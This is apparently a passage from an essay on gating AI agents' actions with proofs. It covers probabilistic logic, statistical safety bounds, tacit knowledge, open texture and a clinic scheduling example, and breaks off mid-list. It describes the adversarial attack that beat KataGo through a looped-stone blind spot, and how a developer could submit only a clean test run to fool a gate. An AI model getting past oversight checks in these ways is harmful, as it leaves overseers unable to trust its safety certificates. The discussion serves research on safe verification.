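A designer might instead let the gate treat a statement as true once its probability reaches some threshold, such as 0.99. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that this leads to a contradiction, now known as the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, ticket 1 will lose with probability 0.999, so the gate accepts that it will lose. The gate accepts the same of every other ticket. Together these statements imply that every ticket will lose, but the gate also has the premise that one will win. As with Jones and the operation, contradictory premises yield a proof for any action. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't solve the problem, because the same contradiction arises with 10,000 tickets.

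Combining the statements causes the problem. The probability that none of the first ten tickets wins is 0.99, which just meets the threshold, but for eleven tickets it falls to 0.989. A gate could forbid proofs from combining statements accepted by this threshold, but that would rule out most useful proofs. Even the payment to Harlow combines three premises from records that are very reliable but not certain.

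Long tasks run into the same arithmetic. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 99%, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the probability that all of them are safe is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

A gate that checks steps one at a time would let every step through, even though the task will probably include a harmful step. For the whole task to be 99% safe, each step has to be about 99.99% safe.

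The figure of 37% assumes that the steps fail independently. If they would all fail in the same circumstances, for instance because they all use the same customer record, the probability that the whole task is safe is still 99%. If no two steps ever fail together, that probability is zero, because the 100 separate 1% chances of failure add up to 100%.

### Writing probabilities into the proof

The lottery paradox disappears if the proof keeps the probability attached to each statement. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, set out a logic for doing this. Its basic statements are inequalities such as

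a₁·w(φ₁) + … + aₖ·w(φₖ) ≥ c

where w(φ) is the probability that φ is true, and c and the a's are fixed numbers. The logic has a complete set of axioms, and a program can always decide whether a collection of such statements could all be true together. That problem is NP-complete, which means that it is in the same class of difficulty as the corresponding problem for ordinary true-or-false logic. A claim follows from the rules exactly when the rules and its denial cannot all be true, so this is a decidable language in which a gate could check statistical arguments.

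For any statements with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the logic yields a lower limit on the probability that they are all true:

P(all true) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

In the lottery, the guaranteed probability that a group of tickets will all lose drops by 0.001 with each ticket added and reaches zero at the thousandth, so no contradiction arises.

The same formula guarantees nothing about 100 steps that are each 99% safe, because the 100 risks of 1% add up to 100%. Proving that all the steps are safe with a probability of about 37% requires the further premise that they are independent. Independence means that the probabilities multiply, so stating it requires a language with products of unknown quantities. That language is also decidable, because multiplication does not make the theory of the real numbers undecidable, as it does for the whole numbers.

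Such a language can easily express the certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which put an upper bound on the probability of a violation. But the logic only derives probabilities from other probabilities, so someone has to supply the initial ones.

### Bounds from harmless trials

Trials are the usual source. Suppose an action causes harm with some unknown probability *p* each time, and *n* independent trials produce no harm. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

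p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 harmless trials, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million harmless trials. One harmful result among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester then needs about 470 trials in total, with no further harm, to get back to 1%. A gate could store this formula as a rule and easily check the calculation.

The 95% describes the method. If the true rate of harm were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of having a rate below 1%, and the difference matters when someone can choose which results to submit. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent that each cause harm 1% of the time. Any one version has about a 5% chance of a clean run, but there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will have one. If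 the developer submits only that run, the gate will certify an agent that is no better than the others, so the gate also needs a record of the failed attempts.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the next case carries the same risk. The gate can sometimes ensure this by selecting cases at random. If an agent has 10,000 messages waiting, and a person inspects 300 chosen at random and finds none harmful, the bound applies to the whole queue, provided the person can recognize harm. Every message had the same chance of being inspected, so no one has to assume that the inspected messages resemble the rest. The bound covers tomorrow's messages only if they resemble today's, because they weren't in the queue when the sample was drawn.

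### Guarantees for learned models

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, attaches a guarantee to the output of any predictive model, even one whose workings nobody understands. For example, a clinic might use a model to predict how many days a patient will need to recover. The clinic applies the model to 99 past patients who were not in its training data and sorts the prediction errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is four days, the clinic reports the model's prediction for the next patient plus or minus four days.

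This range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true answer if the new patient is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that the hundred patients were equally likely to have come in any order. Her error is then equally likely to take any of the hundred ranks, and 90 of those ranks fall within the margin. With *n* past cases and a tolerated failure rate α, the margin is the *k*-th smallest past error, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

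In 2023, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposed several next steps and scored them, and the system discarded those that scored below a conformal threshold. If one step remained, the robot took it, and if several remained, it asked a person to choose. This is similar to letting a robot act only when a step is proven right, but with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

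The guarantee is an average over all cases. A range that is right for 90% of patients overall could be right for 94% of typical patients but only 54% of an unusual tenth. A designer can calibrate the unusual group separately, but then has to choose the group and find enough past cases in it, which brings back the reference class problem.

*Seldonian algorithms*, introduced by Philip Thomas and colleagues in 2019, apply confidence bounds to the choice of behaviour. The designer defines a measure of harm *g*, which should not exceed zero, and a tolerated chance of error δ. If *A(D)* is the behaviour the algorithm selects from data *D*, the algorithm must satisfy

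Pr( g(A(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

A typical version uses one part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on its harm. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the existing behaviour stays in place. In one demonstration, the method adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes.

Both methods assume that future cases arise in the same way as the data, and that assumption can easily fail for an AI agent. Attackers look for inputs unlike the ones in the tests. The agent's own actions also change the cases it sees later, as when customers learn which requests it grants and send more of them.

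### Testing whether a record carries over

Weather forecasting offers some evidence on how well a track record carries over to unfamiliar cases. A warming climate keeps producing conditions more extreme than anything in a model's training data, and earlier AI models underestimated both how often the weather would break records and by how much. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, which produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. It scored their forecasts for 2022 on how well they predicted temperatures and winds beyond the local monthly records from 1979 to 2021.

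For heat and cold, the AI models beat a leading physics-based system at almost every lead time, even far beyond the old records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion about record heat and confirmed it with weather station readings.

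The earlier results may have looked worse than they were because of how the evaluators chose their cases. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If an evaluator looks only at days that turned out to be extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average will seem too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that changing only the dataset they treated as the true weather could reverse the ranking of models, so the scores depend on a choice that the evaluator has to justify.

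Hurricane forecasts are similarly uneven. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a DeepMind model assigned more probability to a storm's actual positions than the physics-based system did for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate peak winds. It would be reasonable to trust these models somewhat beyond familiar conditions, and more for tracks than for winds. But every test of this kind uses past weather, so it cannot prove that the next storm will resemble those tested.

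### Facts or formulas

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2003) argues that no better rule of inference will remove the need for such an assumption. He compares two arguments. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The arguments have the same form, but only the first is good, because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

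According to Norton, the fact about elements licenses the inference. Requiring that the samples belong to a uniform kind doesn't rescue the general rule, because "uniform" must be defined either by particular facts about bismuth and wax, which makes the rule less than universal, or as whatever the rule works for, which is circular. Norton concludes that "All induction is local."

Norton (2014), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, gives the example of Marie Curie, who isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and generalized from its crystals to those of all radium chloride. She did not infer that all radium chloride is in Paris, although her whole sample was. Chemists had already established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, but they had found no such regularity in where substances are located.

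*The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton's later book, distinguishes two ways such an inference can fail. Someone who expects snow next winter because every past winter was snowy may be unlucky in a stable climate. In a warming climate, the same person should not have relied on past winters at all. A confidence bound accounts only for the first kind of failure.

Many philosophers reply that Bayesian probability theory provides a universal rule. One starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Each revision is a deduction that a verifier could check. A Bayesian does not have to assume outright that every case carries the same risk. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an unlimited series of cases as exchangeable is committed to reasoning as if each had the same unknown rate of harm, which the evidence helps to estimate. But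 his theorem does not supply the judgement that the cases are exchangeable.

Norton objects that Bayesian conclusions depend heavily on the starting probabilities. If a Bayesian has no evidence about any of a thousand possible outcomes and gives each a small probability, the probability that the first will not happen is close to one, although nobody has learned anything. Bayesians can answer that the starting probabilities are only personal opinions, or they can use a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Norton replies that opinions do not measure how strongly evidence supports a claim, and that using a set abandons the principle that degrees of support add up like probabilities. Bayesians also cite theorems showing that people with different starting points come to agree as evidence accumulates. Reiss points out that these theorems rely on unrealistic assumptions, such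 as independence between pieces of evidence, and describe only the long run.

Another formal reply makes a more modest promise. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz builds on theorems about forecasters who combine the advice of several methods. Suppose there are *N* methods, and a suitable measure of error gives each forecast a loss between 0 and 1. A forecaster who keeps adjusting the weight on each method according to its past losses can ensure that, over *T* forecasts, the average loss exceeds that of the best single method by no more than

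√( ln N / (2T) )

With ten methods and 1,000 forecasts, this is about 0.034. The result holds for any sequence of events, even one where the future is nothing like the past. The hurricane center uses a related idea in one of its best forecasting aids, which combines models based on their past performance and corrects for their biases.

This theorem seems to be an exception to the claim that every useful inductive method needs a local fact behind it. But it guarantees performance only relative to the available methods. If all ten are dangerous, a combination of them may be dangerous too, so the theorem cannot show that an action is harmless.

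Reiss accepts Norton's case against universal rules but denies that facts alone justify inductions. Scientists also rely on theories that may be false and on idealizations they know are false, such as the assumption in social science that people act rationally. Values matter too, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and records of past cases don't contain that decision. If Reiss is right, a gate's designer must supply more than Norton's theory suggests.

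These views have much the same consequence for a gate, though. Whether the missing premise is a fact, a starting probability or a theory, the designer can add it to the rule base, which makes statistical proofs possible. The designer can also reduce the risk of relying on the premise by investigating it, as Norton recommends, for instance by checking whether the customers have changed since the trials. But any proof that the premise holds for the next case will need a further premise about how the future resembles the past, so this part of the gap is inherent.

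### The clinic's risk estimate

Suppose the clinic has records of 200 past patients whose risk estimates were about as high as this patient's, and 60 of them had complications. Their complication rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 37%, compared with the usual rate of 5%. A designer could close this gap by adding a rule that lets the assistant offer an earlier appointment whenever a slot is free and the lower end of the interval is above 20%. The assistant would then have a proof that it may make the offer.

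The proof assumes that those 200 patients are the right comparison. Among patients of her age, the rate might be only 12%. Perhaps nine past patients match her in age, operation and medication, and three of them had complications. These nine resemble her more closely, but with so few patients, the interval runs from about 7% to 70%. The estimate also leaves out her odd message about the tablets.

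A risk estimate describes what happens to patients under the care they usually receive, and the assistant is proposing to change that care. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of the low rating would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. Similarly, the clinic's estimate could be accurate even if an earlier appointment did nothing for the patients it identifies.

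To find out, the clinic could offer early appointments to a random half of its high-risk patients and compare their results with those of the other half. The clinic can arrange random assignment itself, and according to *The Material Theory of Induction*, this is one of the facts that can justify a statistical inference. If early visits prevented one complication in five, moving 100 such patients would prevent about five complications, even at the lower risk of 24%.

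The gate could use that result as a premise, but it would also need the premise that this patient is like the ones in the trial, which the trial cannot establish. A receptionist would assume this without much thought when acting on it takes only a phone call and an open slot, but a surgeon would want to know much more about the patient before operating.

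## Actions justified by learned judgement that cannot be spelled out

The clinic assistant's second reason for moving the appointment was that the patient's thank-you message seemed odd, though the assistant could not point to any particular warning sign in it. People often make judgements like this. A nurse who rings patients when they sound wrong on the phone may usually be right, even if she cannot explain what sounded wrong.

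Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge *tacit*. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but cannot explain how they do it. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains that he thought hunches and informed guesses also guide scientists towards discoveries, though people cannot always state them as propositions. A proof consists only of stated propositions, so a gate cannot use tacit knowledge until someone finds a way to state it.

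### What someone could write down

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, which differ in what stops people from putting the knowledge into words.

*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of circumstances. The person who has it may be keeping a secret, or may not realize that anyone else needs to be told. In his early research, Collins studied scientists trying to build a new type of laser. Those who worked only from published articles failed, and those who succeeded had spent time with someone whose laser already worked. The length of a particular wire mattered, for example, and some builders had kept it short without knowing that it made a difference.

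Careful questioning can bring out a lot of this knowledge. In the early 1990s, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses who could often tell that a premature baby had an infection before laboratory tests showed it. The nurses put this down to intuition or experience. But when asked about particular cases in detail, they named specific cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A gate's designer could turn cues like these into predicates and rules, so this gap can be closed.

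*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body. A cyclist keeps her balance by making small steering corrections that she could not describe, and she could not follow a written description fast enough for it to help. Engineers have built machines that balance a bicycle by following equations. People cannot state or use this knowledge as rules because of how human bodies and brains work, but a machine may not have the same limits.

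*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Cycling in city traffic requires balance and a sense of when a driver's wave means "go ahead" and when pushing in would be rude. These conventions differ between cities and change over the years. Applying any written rule about them takes further judgement, which Collins thinks people acquire by taking part in the community's life. Language models have picked up a surprising amount of this judgement from text alone. This does not give their designers a list of rules, and any such list would become outdated as the community's habits changed.

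The assistant's reading of the message could involve more than one of these kinds. It may rely on a cue that anyone could name once they noticed it, and also on a shared sense of how patients at this clinic normally say thank you, which no single cue captures.

### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Some philosophers deny that skill is a separate kind of knowledge. The debate goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing truths about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives his best-known argument. Considering a truth is something a person can do well or badly. If doing anything intelligently required first considering some truth intelligently, that step would require another before it, and nobody could begin.

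A gate escapes this regress because its programmers built the verifier to apply the rules without first considering them. This ability is not one of the axioms in the rule base, so even a system that acts only on proof depends on something that works without a proof of its own.

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue against Ryle that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. They add that she must grasp this fact in a practical way, since someone could learn it by watching her and still fall off.

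According to Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, Stanley and Williamson's paper set off the contemporary debate and met much resistance. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that they give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, uses the case of Henry M., a patient with amnesia who could learn and keep new skills but not new facts. If skills were knowledge of facts, he should have been unable to acquire them. A defender of Stanley and Williamson can answer that Henry M. did know the relevant facts in the practical manner and had lost only the ability to recall and report them. The more this answer relies on the practical manner, the less their position seems to differ from Ryle's.

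Who is right makes little difference for a gate. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the nurse knows a truth such as "this is how a patient sounds when he is getting worse", where "this" refers to something she heard. She can write the sentence down, but reading it won't make a verifier any better at recognizing the sound.

### Judgements made by neural networks

A neural network is an odd case because, in one sense, none of its knowledge is tacit. All of it is stored as numbers, usually called weights, from which the output is calculated. A verifier could repeat the calculation to prove that a given network produces a score of 0.98 for a given photograph. But this would prove only the score. To infer a fact about the patient, the gate also needs a rule linking high scores to that fact, and the weights do not supply one.

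In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two separate groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time. Eye specialists had no way to tell a patient's sex from such photographs. The researchers' heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, which are the main features of any retinal photograph.

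Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. On a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays. Radiologists do not know how to read race from an X-ray. The team tested several possible explanations, but none came close to accounting for the result. Predictions based on body mass index alone scored 0.55, for instance, and those based on the patients' diseases scored 0.61. The networks still did well after the team filtered the images so heavily that experts could no longer tell they were X-rays. In 2024, William Lotter found that the way hospitals take and process the images influences such predictions, which may explain part of the effect.

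These results are a problem for a gate that forbids decisions based on race. The gate could easily prove that the agent's program received no field labelled "race". But if the program received an X-ray, it may have had that information anyway, and nobody could point to the part of the image that carried it.

### Complete rules, impossibly long proofs

Both medical cases lack a premise connecting the network's score to the patient. Board games show that a proof can be out of reach even when no premise is missing. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine which moves are legal and who has won. In principle, a program could work out the value of every position from those rules alone.

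Chess programs normally *search*, which means that they look through possible sequences of future moves before choosing one. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a network that plays without searching. They had Stockfish, a leading search program, evaluate the moves available in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion examples. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict those evaluations from the position alone. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. When the network rated several moves as almost certain wins, it sometimes switched between them without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose in those cases only.

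Suppose an agent behind a gate wants to play one of this network's moves, and the gate demands a proof that the move wins. The proof has to give an answer to every reply the opponent could make, then an answer to every reply after that, and so on until checkmate. If the opponent has about *r* replies each time and mate comes on the player's *n*-th move, counting the proposed move as the first, the number of lines to cover is

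r^(n − 1)

If the opponent has 30 possible replies to each move, proving a win in five moves means checking 810,000 lines, which a computer can do quickly. Proving a win in 20 moves means checking about 10^28. A proof can save work by checking a position only once when several lines lead to it, but chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions.

For some simpler games, researchers have carried out such a proof. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The project began in 1989, used as many as 200 computers at once, and built a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa announced the same result for Othello, which has about 10^28 positions. Both proofs start from the opening position and cover only enough of the game to establish the result,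 so they may not help an agent that reaches some other position after a few poor moves by both sides.

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess generalized to boards of any size, deciding whether a player can force a win is *EXPTIME-complete*. This means that any method for deciding it takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case. The theorem does not establish how hard the problem is on the ordinary board, which is a single case with finitely many positions.

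Adding axioms about chess would therefore not help much, since the existing rules already imply every answer. The designer could instead require proof of a weaker claim, such as "This move does not allow the opponent to force mate within three moves", which a computer can prove and check in moments. But many strong moves have long-term merits, such as a slightly better arrangement of pawns, and a gate that accepted only short proofs would have no basis for choosing them over harmless but pointless moves.

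The opposite mismatch occurs in chess endgames. Databases now give the exact result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, including one in which a player can force mate in 549 moves. The database proves that each of those moves is right, yet grandmasters cannot see the purpose of most of them. A gate that requires proof would accept these moves and reject the grandmaster's well-judged pawn move, although only the pawn move comes with a reason that a person could understand.

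### Turning the judgement into stated concepts

One way to close the gap is to find out what the network has learned and write it down. The most ambitious attempt studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human at chess by playing itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were not well represented in human games.

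Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's choices in some of them, all four did better on new positions based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that humans lack, and that humans can learn it. Four people is a very small sample, and grandmasters may improve a little on any type of puzzle with practice. Still, it is impressive that players at this level could learn anything new from a collection of positions.

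This success is only limited help to a gate. The grandmasters learned from examples, and what they learned may be as hard to put into words as what they knew before. The concept has an exact definition, as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and a program can calculate how strongly a position shows it. But there is no proof that a move which fits the concept is a good one.

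Work on retinal photographs has come closer to usable rules. In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained their own network to tell men's retinas from women's and used heat maps and similar tools to form 14 hypotheses about the difference. Nine held up on a second set of images, and five of those held up on a third. Men's eyes, for example, tended to have longer blood vessels with more branches. The researchers taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance beforehand and did much better afterwards. Anyone can measure the length of a blood vessel, so these features would make good predicates. A rule built on them would still express only a tendency, so it would have the weaknesses of the "most A are B" pattern.

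Simplified rules also tend to lose accuracy. In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton measured this loss on a standard test in which programs identify handwritten digits. A neural network got 99.21% right. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of branching tests, got 94.45% when it learned directly from the data and 96.76% when it learned by imitating the network. Imitation closed about half of the gap, but the tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the network. Each of the tree's tests was also a learned comparison with the whole image, rather than a predicate such as "has a closed loop at the top".

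Cynthia Rudin has argued that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data already consist of meaningful columns. She and her colleagues showed that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences could predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that some American courts use. A short list of rules may well be able to replace a network that works from a clinic's table of ages and diagnoses, but an image or a message from someone who is worried has no such columns until somebody works out what they should be.

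### When experts have to be the answer key

Judging which research is worth doing is a harder case than the digits and the retinas, which had known answers. Often the only available standard is the opinion of experienced people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models share the judgement of researchers who work on preventing harm from AI systems.

A model wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

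Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals for a question preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77% for the 92 selected pairs, and it was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. So experts share some judgement about research, but mainly where one proposal is clearly better and the expert is sure of it.

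Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' choice 60% of the time. The other models did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Progress on those tests had evidently not improved this kind of judgement. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way.

The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it chose correctly in only about a quarter of the other 18.

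Baig and colleagues also tried to pass on the experts' judgement directly, by giving the models the scoring guide that the researchers had used and, in some trials, examples of the researchers' preferences. The examples improved some models but not others. The models' explanations of their choices often relied on crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. The scoring guide contained what the experts could say about a good proposal, but that was not enough for the models to reproduce the experts' choices.

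Recordings of the discussions help explain why. In about a third of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, found its wording confusing or did not know about earlier work. A colleague can quickly clear up these relational problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and more information about the proposals might not have led them to agree.

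A reader commenting on the *TASTE* post objects that neither side had a fair chance. People spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, especially since Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer. The test measures quick judgement, which is the kind that would be hardest to get through a gate.

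Other tests suggest that the outcome depends on the kind of judgement involved. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) mention claims from broader analyses that AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds a human expert baseline. In their own test, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *rTaste* (2026) had agents propose five inexpensive experiments and choose one, and found no evidence that the chosen experiment was better than the first one they wrote.

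If models see promising directions that human experts overlook, disagreeing with the experts would not count against them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence on whether they do. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using literature up to 2025, which the researchers compared with what scientists published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that scientists went on to pursue. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest marks to the AI ideas that matched no human paper.

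### Relying on the record

If nobody can state the reasons behind a judgement, a designer can look at how often the judgement has been right. A gate could then accept the retina network's output because of its results on 12,026 patients, without explaining what the network detects. The justification becomes statistical. It uses the same formulas as other statistical justifications to bound the risk of error, and it also has to assume that the next case resembles the earlier ones.

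A track record also requires known outcomes. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had the chance to learn from prompt, clear feedback. A chess player who blunders usually finds out within a few moves. Someone who judges proposals for preventing a future disaster may never find out whether they were right, so the record would consist of agreement with other people whose judgement has been tested no better.

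Even an excellent record can hide a serious weakness, as happened in Go. Players place stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any human. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker lets KataGo form a closed loop of stones, then surrounds it. KataGo keeps treating the loop as safe until it is too late to save it.

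The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, but ordinary amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned its strategy and won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without help from a computer.

The problem was not apparent from the enormous number of games KataGo had already played, because such loops rarely arise between players who are simply trying to play well. If a fatal position arises in one ordinary game in a million, a tester who watches 10,000 games has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The tester's estimate of KataGo's strength would be accurate for ordinary opponents but useless for predicting games against someone who has found the loop.

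The weakness was hard to remove even after it was known. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including further training on looped positions, and then trained new attackers that defeated all three. One won 91% of its games against the version that KataGo's developers had trained on such positions, mostly by using variations on the same idea.

The flaw would have been easier to find if KataGo had relied on a written rule for deciding when a group is safe, because a Go player could have read the rule and asked whether it worked for loops. Written rules fail too, as the telephone company's rule about overdue bills did, but people can look for exceptions before the rule causes damage. With an unexplained skill, they have to search for failures by trial and error and cannot tell when they have found them all.

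This matters more when people might try to exploit it. An agent that reads messages from strangers will face people who try one wording after another until one works, whereas the patients whose photographs went into the retina study were not trying to deceive the network.

### The odd thank-you

The clinic could first try to find out what the assistant noticed. Suppose a nurse compares the message with the patient's earlier ones and sees that she is asking about a course of tablets she should have finished a week ago. The designer could then add a rule that lets the assistant offer an earlier appointment to anyone who asks about a medicine after the course should have ended. The gate can check the date and the name of the medicine, so this part of the gap closes. The rule would not help with the next patient, whose message may be odd in some other way.

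If the nurse finds nothing, the clinic could test the assistant's judgement as a whole. For a year, the assistant could flag messages that seem worrying without acting on them, while a nurse rings every flagged patient and an equal number of others. If 120 of 400 flagged patients turned out to need earlier care, compared with 8 of the 400 others, the assistant's judgement would clearly be useful, and a rule could allow it to make an offer whenever it flags a message.

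The proof would show that the assistant flagged this message and that its past flags were useful, but it could not show that anything is wrong with this patient. The assistant's track record might also become less reliable once patients learned that certain phrases got them an earlier slot. The clinic would have to keep phoning randomly selected patients to notice the change, and it might still miss a rare kind of message that the assistant always misreads.

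But an offer needs little support. If the patient accepts, she has asked for the change, and the gate's original rule already allows the assistant to move her appointment at her request. The assistant's hunch only has to justify contacting her. If she does not reply, perhaps because she is too ill to look at her phone, the assistant again has only its hunch to act on, and a worried receptionist would probably keep ringing.

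## Requirements that no formula defines

The clinic's handbook lets staff bring a patient in early "where her condition warrants it", but nobody knew how to turn that clause into a formula for the scheduling assistant. Many everyday duties raise the same problem. A landlord must make repairs within a reasonable time, a travel agent must find a suitable hotel, and a carer must be kind. People mostly agree about the clear cases, but they have no definition of "reasonable", "suitable" or "kind" that a verifier could apply to a new case.

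### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have this problem to some degree. He called it *open texture*, or in German "Porosität der Begriffe" (the porosity of concepts), according to Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew gigantic, or that came back to life after dying. Speakers have never had to decide whether such an animal would be a cat, so their use of the word doesn't settle the question.

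He distinguished this from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a more precise word can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. No such agreement can eliminate open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will arise. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", which was clear enough until one woman could provide the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up. Speakers can coin terms such as "gestational mother" for that case, but the new terms may also have gaps.

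Some philosophers exempt scientific terms from open texture, arguing that chemists discover what gold is and that their findings settle every future case. Even if they are right about gold, no science will discover what makes a hotel suitable. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating what words mean from what speakers can know. This criticism matters less for a gate that requires proof, because a proof cannot start from a premise that has no truth value or from one that nobody can establish.

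Even a gate's own predicates, which a program always evaluates as true or false, can fail to match the ordinary phrases they stand for in any case the programmer did not foresee. For example, the program for "named by the user" might search the user's messages for the payee's name. If the user pastes in a neighbour's email that complains about Dunmore, the program returns "true", though few people would say that the user had named Dunmore as a payee.

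### No vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gives the best-known legal example. A rule against taking vehicles into a public park plainly forbids cars, but it applies less clearly to bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart says that such words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction from the rule cannot settle the debatable cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for choosing an answer. Hart thinks the choice can still be rational if it rests on some idea of what the law ought to be.

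Suppose the park installs an automatic barrier, and its program needs a definition. The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) suggest how a judge might extract one from past decisions, by noticing what the banned objects have in common:

- V1. A vehicle is anything people normally use on land that has four wheels and can carry a person.

This settles cars and vans. As the notes point out, it also bans wheelchairs and lets in helicopters. The park-keepers add two clauses:

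- V2. Anything that a motor propels is also a vehicle.
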